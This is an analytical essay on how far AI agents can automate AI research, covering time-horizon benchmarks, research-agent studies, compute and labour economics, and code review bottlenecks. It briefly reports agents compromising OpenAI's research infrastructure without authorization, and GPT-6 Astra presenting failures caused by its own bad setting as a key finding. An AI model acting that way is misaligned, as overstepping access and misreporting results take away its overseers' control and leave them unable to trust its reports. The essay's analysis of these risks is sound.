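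Stricter criteria and larger tasks lowered some models' scores much more than others'. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the previous version of the benchmark to 45.5% on this one, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. A company choosing between them by the older version would have seen a gap of 10.4 points instead of 27.8.

Paying for more computation doesn't reliably improve results. Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task on its high setting and $44.70 on its maximum setting, and the maximum setting scored lower than the one just below it. At these prices, a developer can afford many attempts at the same task but still needs a way to tell which attempt is right.

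Human code does not always meet the standard either. In 80% of the tasks, the final reference solution differs from the change the project had accepted, partly because Cognition's reviews kept finding subtle problems in the accepted changes. An AI agent found a security flaw in one of them.

FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from UC Berkeley, is closer to research. Each of its 48 tasks takes the code behind a published computer science paper and deletes the part that implements the paper's main contribution. An agent then has five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that beats the original. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 22. With so few tasks, the gap between the two models could be due to chance. The results are stronger evidence that current agents can often write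 research code that beats the published version when they have a working codebase and a measurable goal.

The company's figures and the outside ones don't contradict each other. Anthropic measures real work, including work on its own training systems, but it chooses what to publish and uses its own model as the judge. The evaluator METR had unusually wide access to the company, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outside tests have stricter and more public standards, but they use open-source projects rather than training runs, and SWE-bench shows the risk of trusting any one benchmark. Both kinds of evidence suggest that models write working code most of the time but still make mistakes that a careful expert would reject. Neither measures how often an agent's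 experiment gives a believable but false result, which is the number that matters most here.

Progress on obvious errors may also be faster than progress on silent ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answer. Developers can train a model on millions of such problems, but they can train it to avoid silent errors this way only if they can already detect them.

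### Throwaway experiments and production runs

A developer can put up with very bad code in an experiment that it will run once and delete. The code can be slow, ugly and impossible for anyone else to understand, and it can crash half the time. The smallest run in OpenRSI's sample task uses 17.6 GPU-hours, or about $35 at the $2 hourly price assumed earlier, and a crash usually wastes only part of that.

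A production training run is different because the company can't casually start it again. At the same price, 100,000 GPUs cost $4.8 million a day. The program regularly saves copies of the weights. If it saves one every hour, a crash costs at most about $200,000 of computing, plus the time needed to restart. A silent bug can damage every copy saved after it takes effect. The company may have to throw away about $34 million of computing if nobody notices the bug for a week, and the damaged model may do the next round of research if nobody notices at all.

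Production code therefore needs much more careful checking, but there is much less of it. In Karpathy's experiment, the agent tried 700 changes and kept 20. Only those 20 would have to meet production standards, and a developer could have them rewritten, reviewed and tested at several scales before a large run. Engineers can also read them line by line, as long as there are few enough for the available staff.

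The code that scores the experiments needs the same care from the start, even if the experiments are disposable, because one bug in it can corrupt thousands of results. Scoring code is usually short and rarely changes, which makes it easier to check. A developer can work out the correct loss by hand for a tiny example and compare it with the program's answer, which would expose the filler bug. The developer can also search the training data for passages from the test. Planting known bugs in experiments and counting how many the tests and reviewers find would measure the share of errors they catch, since a figure such as nine in ten is a guess until someone measures it.

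Models can already help with all of these checks, but they seem to be much worse at deciding what to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents routinely write ordinary software tests, but designing an evaluation is harder. A research loop needs both, and for now it still depends on people to design the evaluations.

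## Whether a model can run a research project

Many research jobs, such as designing an evaluation, cannot be handed over with complete instructions. The objection that language models lack agency is mostly about this kind of work. "Agency" covers at least four abilities: starting without being asked, persisting over a long task, recovering from failure, and choosing what to work on. Helm-Burger replied that the developer's own software would start each step and pass the results along. That deals with starting, but it is less clear how much it helps with the other three.

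### Starting without being asked

A language model does nothing until a program sends it some text. If a company wants research to continue overnight, it can write a program that looks for idle GPUs and sends a model the next question on a list. When the list runs out, the program can ask a model to read the latest results and add new questions. The loop can therefore keep running even though the model has no drive of its own.

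Researchers also show initiative when they notice something odd in a result and investigate it without being asked. A scaffold can prompt a model to do this too, for instance by asking it every night whether anything in the logs looks strange. But large training runs produce strange numbers all the time, so the answer is useful only if the model has the judgement to tell which ones are worth investigating.

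Agents can also take too much initiative. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. A company that runs thousands of agents may lose more time to their unauthorized actions than to their lack of initiative.

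### How long a task a model can finish

The usual measure of persistence is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, introduced it. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in programming and machine learning, and then gave the tasks to language models. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the time people had needed. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

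In a simple version of this curve, a model with horizon *h* has the following odds of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)ᵏ

Here *p* is the probability of success, and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 27 hours and *k* = 1, the curve gives these figures:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
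| 16 minutes | 99% |
| 3 hours | 90% |
| 6 hours 45 minutes | 80% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 108 hours | 20% |

The hours refer to the length of the task, not the model's working time, which may be much shorter. A model with a long horizon may also be unreliable on tasks of that length. A developer that wanted 90% reliability from this model without checking its results could only give it tasks of about three hours or less.

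The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase per year. If that continued, the horizon would reach about 170 hours, a month of full-time work, within another ten months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models already match or beat, more often than not, the skilled people it tested.

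A scaffold can keep a model working on a project well beyond the model's time horizon if the work divides into parts. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that together made one class of errors at Anthropic a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about ten hours per fix, which a model with a horizon of a day or so can manage. If one fix failed, the others were presumably still useful.

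A research project is harder to divide up, because the fifth experiment depends on what the fourth one showed. The scaffold can save and reload the agent's notes, but the agent still has to write down what later sessions will need. If it records that a method failed but not that it tried only one learning rate, it will start every later session with the wrong conclusion.

### How far to trust the hours

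METR has few long tasks to measure models with. In early 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more. METR had often guessed how long people would need for the long tasks instead of timing them, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was much too low. The 27 hours that METR measured in November is close to her January forecast, although the change of tasks makes the comparison loose.

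The choice of statistical method affects a model's estimated time horizon more when the model can do nearly every task in the collection. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for earlier models less.

The human times also contain errors. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which makes a task look shorter than it is if many people failed at it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting the failures would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

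The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation. Because the trend is so steep, even an error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon amounts to only a little over four months of progress. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true trend could be steeper.

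Doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal amounts of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so the later part of the trend is more impressive.

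A bigger doubt is whether success on tasks with checkable answers predicts success at research. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks its staff give them that would take a person two to four hours. On the simple curve above, a model with a 27-hour horizon would finish about 90% of such tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison of the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The horizons estimated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

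Naam converted scores on a general capability index into METR horizons, so the exact multiples depend on that conversion. METR's tasks also come with full instructions, whereas a researcher may leave background out of a request or change the goal partway through. This difference probably explains much of the gap, but real projects also involve incomplete instructions and changing goals, so OpenAI's figure is the better guide to how much of a project an agent can handle today.

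Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This seriously weakens the case for extrapolating the trend to whole research projects. But the period is short, and researchers may have been giving the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

### Recovering from failure

When a program crashes, the scaffold can return the error message to the model and prompt it to try again. Agents are now very good at fixing these errors. OpenAI reports that several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments, that attendance fell during 2026, and that one team stopped holding them.

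Recovery is much harder when nothing has crashed and the results are merely bad or strange. Epoch AI asked agents to do some of its staff's work, including a pilot experiment on other language models. GPT-6 Astra set those models' response length limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A scaffold could flag every run that hits its length limit, but only if a programmer had anticipated that problem.

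An agent also has to decide when to give up on an idea. Suppose one idea in ten is good, a good idea fails its first test half the time because of a bug or a poor setting, and a bad idea fails 95% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the idea is good drops from 10% to 5.5%. If a second test of a good idea also succeeds half the time, retesting has a 2.8% chance of revealing a good idea, compared with 5% for testing a new one.

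An agent with plenty of equally promising ideas should therefore move on after one failure, even though it will discard half of the good ones. But it should retry an idea that is unusually promising or whose failure has a likely explanation. A developer can write "always try twice" or "never try twice" into a scaffold, but neither rule separates these cases from the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 faced this kind of decision in InnovationEval, when it gave up on a method that was known to work.

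For now, people help agents recover from some of their mistakes. In the six months before September 2026, people at OpenAI intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Some may have intervened because they changed their minds about the task, but the agents would presumably have succeeded less often without any intervention.

### Two attempts at a whole project

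In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which agents ran an AI safety project from start to finish. They worked on the problem of getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The weak model labels examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. The strong model could learn to copy the mistakes, so the aim is to find a training method that brings out abilities beyond its supervisor's.

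The score is the share of the gap closed between the weak model (the floor) and the strong model trained on correct answers (the ceiling):

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the two human researchers, who closed 23% of the gap, would have reached 64.6%, and the agents, who closed 97%, would have reached 79.4%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, shared findings with other agents working in parallel, and used the results to decide what to try next. According to Anthropic, the only meaningful thing people did was set the direction.

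The comparison with the researchers is less one-sided than it looks, because the agents worked for 800 hours and the two researchers worked for about a week, or around 80 hours in total. Still, the agents cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, and because they worked in parallel, the 800 hours could take much less calendar time. A company could easily afford many such projects at once. The poor transfer to production-scale models, mentioned earlier, is a more serious limitation.

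Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a more open-ended task in the July 2026 study of two unpublished papers described earlier. The agents did all the engineering themselves in six days, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

The agents in both studies could start a project, work on it for days and fix their own programs. The studies differed in what the agents could learn as they worked. Anthropic's agents got a score after every experiment showing how much of the gap they had closed, so an agent with poor judgement could still make progress by dropping whatever scored badly.

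The agents in the other study had to decide for themselves what counted as progress. To control a chatbot's personality precisely, for example, a researcher has to choose a way of measuring personality, decide how precise is precise enough, and notice if the chatbot gets worse at something else. An agent that makes one of these choices badly can spend the remaining days improving the wrong thing. The agents in this study settled on their hypotheses too early, and they had no score from which they could tell that they should go back.

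More money would probably have helped these agents less than it helped Anthropic's. A developer can pay for ten times as many attempts and keep the best if it has a good way to score them, but otherwise it needs an expert to read ten times as many reports.

The two studies also set different standards. Anthropic's agents had to beat what two people could do in a week. The other study's agents had to satisfy researchers who had worked on the same question long enough to write a paper about it, and who may have preferred their own approach. Many capable people would not meet this second standard after six days of work.

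A developer could try to turn the second kind of project into the first by inventing a score for it. That is sometimes possible, but designing the score is itself research. Anthropic's researchers could calculate their ceiling only because they had the correct answers. The project is meant to prepare for a time when models know more than their supervisors, when nobody will have those answers.

### Choosing what to work on

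When there is no score, an agent depends on research taste. Anthropic tested a small part of this using real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took a detour that did not help. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher's next step or the tested model's was better.

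There were 129 such moments. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so these figures do not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers. Suppose a researcher makes a good choice 90% of the time and a model 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In a sample containing only the researcher's mistakes, the model will do better about 70% of the time, although it makes three times as many mistakes overall. Anthropic says the comparison is not like-for-like and treats the human choice as a yardstick.

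The improvement from one model to the next is better evidence, since every model was tested on the same moments. It amounts to about 17 of the 129 moments, more than chance alone would usually produce. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge knew that the researcher's step had led nowhere and could only guess where the model's suggestion would have led, so a suggestion might have won only because it differed from the researcher's step.

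The test also covers decisions that take effect within hours. Anthropic argues that day-to-day research is largely a chain of such decisions. That is true of debugging a training run, but each step can be sensible even if the project was not worth starting. One employee quoted in Anthropic's essay said people's advantage is still in "seeing the bigger picture".

Poor taste in choosing projects costs a developer more when each project is expensive to run. Suppose one possible project in 20 is worth doing. A good researcher picks a worthwhile one a fifth of the time, and a model picks at random. On average, the researcher needs five projects per success and the model needs 20. If each project takes an afternoon on one GPU, a large company would hardly notice the cost of the extra 15. If each takes 10,000 GPUs for a month, at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, a success costs about $72 million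 with the researcher's choices and $288 million with the model's.

Anthropic suggests that taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The comparison is not very close, because the internet is full of jokes and people's reactions to them, while the outcome of a research direction may take years to become clear. Newsroom America makes the related point that reinforcement learning works well in programming and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm.

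METR's tests of judgement fit this explanation. For example, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

A developer has some material for teaching taste, because its records show what its researchers chose to do and what happened next. Anthropic's 129 moments came from records like these, and a company could collect many more. The records cannot show what would have happened if the researchers had chosen differently, though a company could sometimes run the experiment they skipped. This would work for a choice between two learning rates but be very expensive for a choice between two research programmes.

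### How much companies delegate

Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be too generous to Claude. A modest bias would not explain such a large rise unless the raters or their standards changed between February and August.

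An agent's share of the work is also different from its share of the important decisions. Suppose a person spends two hours choosing a question, and an agent then does work on it that would have taken a person 98 hours. The agent could fairly be credited with leading 98% of the hours, but if the question was a poor one, all that work was wasted. The share also doesn't measure how much the agent speeds up the company's research as a whole.

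The same difficulty applies to OpenAI's records. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced in August 2026, which is consistent with the company's statement that people still set the research priorities. But a decision takes far fewer words than the code that implements it, so planning would be a small fraction of the text even if agents did all the planning.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built the automated research intern described earlier, a goal it had set a year before. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. Its definition of an intern includes some multi-day tasks but no required success rate. The claim to have built one is therefore compatible with the November figure of 46% on tasks of two to four hours, since a system that fails at most multi-day tasks can still complete some.

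The word "intern" also fits because a human intern works on questions that somebody else has chosen, and a supervisor checks the results. But good interns learn from a summer in one team and need less supervision by the end. A model's weights stay the same from task to task unless the developer trains it further, so anything it learns about the project has to go into its notes or into the next model.

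Epoch AI's test of models on its own work is the best outside check on these claims, because Epoch judges the models by the standard it sets for employees. The tasks include planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Staff wrote a list of criteria for each task, and Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if the output met all of them. In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

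Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean 65% of the job is done, because the models may have met the easier criteria. When planning research, for example, they could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. A researcher would have sent back or revised every output.

Newer models did not change this result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, including the two at the top of Epoch's general capability index, and none met the employee standard. Epoch studies trends in AI and does not train large models, so its work only partly resembles the work in a research loop. But it has no obvious reason to overstate the models' abilities, and its tasks require them to gather their own background information, as a real project does.

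The average score may also understate progress, because Epoch removes tasks that the models have mastered. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

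## What money does not quickly remove

Even if models could do most research tasks as well as people, research might speed up much less than the models do. Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to work out the benefit of adding processors, describes the simplest version of the problem. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

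Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 hours of that work ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 hours, about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so the speed-up can never exceed five times.

The Interconnects newsletter essay *Lossy self-improvement* applies the law to the idea of 10,000 AI researchers in a data centre. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Models that direct other models will probably reach a similar limit, according to the essay.

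The law assumes that the mix of work in a project stays the same, but a company can change it. Suppose the team spends ten of the 20 human hours arguing about which of two methods to build. Once AI makes building fast, the team can build both and compare them, which doubles the AI's work but removes the argument. With AI ten times faster, the project then takes 26 hours, only slightly less than the 28 it would take otherwise. With AI 100 times faster, it takes 11.6 hours, which is 8.6 times faster than the original project and well above the supposed ceiling of five.

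The share of research tasks that only people can do may also shrink. In the economic model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each 1% improvement in AI technology reduces that share by a fixed percentage. If it fell from 20% to 10%, the maximum speedup would rise from fivefold to tenfold. But the paper deliberately leaves shortages of experiment compute out of its model, and better AI does not remove those shortages as directly.

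### Labour and experiment compute

Economists treat research output *R* as a function of labour *L* and experiment compute *C*. Labour here includes work by people and AI. We can set today's value of all three to 1 and ask what happens to output if labour rises tenfold while compute stays the same.

Suppose research labour *L* and compute *C* both start at 1, and labour then grows tenfold while compute stays fixed. If the two are strict complements, research output is *R* = min(*L*, *C*) and does not rise, because the extra researchers have to wait for GPUs. If they are perfect substitutes with equal weights, *R* = (*L* + *C*)/2 and output rises 5.5-fold, because good thinking can fully replace experiments. The Cobb-Douglas form, *R* = *L*ᵃ*C*¹⁻ᵃ, lies between them. With *a* = 0.5, output rises by a factor of 10⁰·⁵, or about 3.2. Each further researcher adds less, but output has no upper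 limit.

A more general formula, called CES, covers all three cases:

*R* = [*aL*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*C*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The inputs are perfect substitutes at ρ = 1, and the formula approaches Cobb-Douglas as ρ nears 0 and strict complements as ρ becomes very negative. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. If σ is above 1, one input can replace the other fairly easily, and if it is below 1, output has a ceiling when only one input grows.

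| Case, with equal weights | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict complements | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ρ = −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.7) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.8) | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 500 | no ceiling |

The three middle rows are close together at ten times the labour and far apart at 1,000 times. A company whose research sped up about threefold after a tenfold rise in labour would therefore have trouble telling whether it was close to a ceiling or far from one.

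### The dispute over which case fits

Epoch AI has made the sceptical argument using one study's estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that, if the same figure held for AI and compute stayed fixed, software progress could never go more than about six times as fast as today, however many capable AI researchers a company had. Other economic estimates give ceilings between 2 and about 100 times today's pace.

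Factory studies are a doubtful guide to AI research. The ratio of labour to capital in them typically varies by about a factor of two, but the argument about AI extrapolates over several factors of ten. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Forethought thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible, because very capable researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop the hopeless ones early. It estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which is an informed judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers rather than a measurement.

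Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected staff numbers, wages, computing prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If each researcher needed a fixed amount of computing, computing's share of research budgets would have fallen. It rose instead, and they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes labour and compute easy substitutes.

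Their second version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, instead of raw compute. As the largest runs grew, these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, but companies spent a larger share on them, as expected if researchers couldn't do without them. The estimate was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for strict complements. The same 27 observations therefore support opposite answers, depending on which input is counted.

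The data are also poor. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would matter little, since the method relies on changes. But if the ratio changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong, as they acknowledge, because a constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 (easy substitutes) to 0.89 (mild complements) when they calculated computing prices differently.

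*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed that experiments used a third as much compute as training runs. The two definitions of research compute may differ, but this is a large gap for the central variable.

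History is poor evidence of how much researchers contribute on their own, because labour and compute grew together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that gains which seem to come from more researchers may have depended on more compute.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate the Cobb-Douglas exponents from spending. In a competitive market, an input's exponent should roughly equal its share of spending. They guess that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, which leaves a third for labour. Ten times the labour would then give only 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, times the output. This calculation assumes the Cobb-Douglas case, so it can't be used to test whether that case is right. Ho and Whitfill would rather randomly give researchers different compute budgets and see how much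 each group discovers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Whether small experiments are enough

How much a fixed supply of chips limits the company's research depends largely on the kind of experiments it needs. If a better training method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, the company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. Forethought concludes that experiments are not really a fixed input. But if the company needs experiments close to the size of its largest model, the better method doesn't let it run more of them, because the largest model uses the method too and grows to fill the available compute.

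One crux of the debate, according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, is whether the important advances carry over from small models to large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the pessimists some support, because much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of innovations that, like the Transformer, help more at larger scales.

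Forethought has a good reply to the objection that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of these experiments that anyone could run fell. If they were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and it apparently didn't. The reply would be stronger if the number of researchers had stayed the same, since the extra people may have made up for the missing experiments, though in that case researchers would have substituted for experiments to some degree.

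There is also some direct evidence that thinking can replace compute. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research taste, measures an AI researcher's compute multiplier. Claude Opus 5 achieved higher multipliers when it generated more tokens per run. In the most extreme of four settings, it could not idle between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This result is hard to reconcile with thinking and compute being strict complements, at least for experiments that fit into a benchmark. It provides little evidence about a training method that only works on a very large model.

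### Chips, power and waiting

AI labour itself runs on chips, so a company can't really increase it tenfold without taking compute from experiments. If the extra agents took a fifth of the chips used for experiments, the Cobb-Douglas gain with equal exponents would fall from 3.2-fold to 2.8-fold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have been 1% or less at the start, so this competition for chips hardly mattered until recently.

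A rich company can buy more chips, but it can't quickly make the world's supply grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes nearly two years. One company can get there sooner by outbidding the others, but they can't all do this at once. The chips also need buildings and electricity. In the United States, local opposition ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years came to $85 billion.

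A company must still decide how to allocate its chips. Interconnects notes that the early gains from AI-assisted research came from local optimisations costing less than $1 million a day, and doubts that any company would give an automated system billions of dollars of compute for its own experiments. Research leaders would still argue over large research bets, which the essay considers a lasting but not very large source of friction.

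Large training runs take weeks or months, and more chips shorten them only up to a point. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so a company can't run all the steps at once. It can use larger batches and take fewer steps, but beyond a certain size larger batches stop helping, as Defazio's small-scale experiments showed.

Suppose a new model takes two months of research, three months of training and one month of testing. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the cycle shrinks from 6 months to 4.2, which is only 1.4 times faster. The company could release models more often by starting the next round of research while the current model trains. But each improvement would still take more than four months to reach the agents meant to use it to find the next one. A company in a hurry would probably rely on changes to the scaffold or to post-training instead.

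Experiments also cause delays, though on a smaller scale. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an infinite supply of the best researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries have to come before others.

### What happens to review

Human attention is another input that a company can't buy quickly, since a new reviewer needs time to learn the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests, or accepted code changes, per engineer. The company gave its staff AI tools with no spending limits.

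Ten months later, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the order. AI accounted for only part of this 2.09-fold rise. A stricter comparison, with colleagues in the same month, gives an estimated 1.46-fold increase from using AI. Even this estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using it. The gain was 44% in newer code repositories but only about 12% in those created before 2022, and the latter was too small to distinguish from chance.

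The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because more people were writing code, while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review covered 84% of changes, up from about 19%.

The company was able to double its output despite the need for review because it let people review less. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, which is mildly reassuring about code quality, but this measure doesn't capture slow damage or unnoticed faults. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. An AI developer could likewise gain speed by reducing human review, but its staff would then understand less of the code that trains and tests its models.

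*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a related pattern in AI developers' open-source repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such a trace, but that gap disappears after adjusting for who wrote the changes. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", human review fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so part of the difference comes from the people rather than the tools.

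Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined whether extra code becomes finished software. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with similar developers a year earlier. Those who had adopted every generation of AI tools, up to autonomous agents, produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved bundles of related changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

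Demirer and colleagues explain this with human bottlenecks at the later stages, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort that follows it. In the CES formula with equal weights, that would cap the gain from unlimited code at 26%. A research company may be less constrained, because an experiment can be useful without being packaged for the public. Developers may also have had no reason to publish releases more often. Still, growth in code is a poor guide to growth in what the code is meant to produce.

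### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what this implied for researcher uplift. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI gave no help with the other half, and that a line of code was worth as much as before. A Cobb-Douglas formula that combines coding and other work then gives an uplift of 8⁰·⁵, or about 2.8.

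Surprisingly, the answer hardly depends on how well coding can replace other work, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9 |

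If coding and other research work are complements, researchers wouldn't want much extra code unless it became extremely quick to produce, which would free a lot of time for their other work. If they are substitutes, researchers move into coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the eightfold rise in code output. The two effects nearly cancel, partly by luck, because they cancel most exactly when code output rises about 7.4-fold. Allowing for AI to speed up unimportant code more than important code lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7, and Kwa's own central figure is about 2.5.

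The weak assumption is that the lines of code are equally valuable. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. He replies that AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, so wordier code can't explain most of the later rise to eight times.

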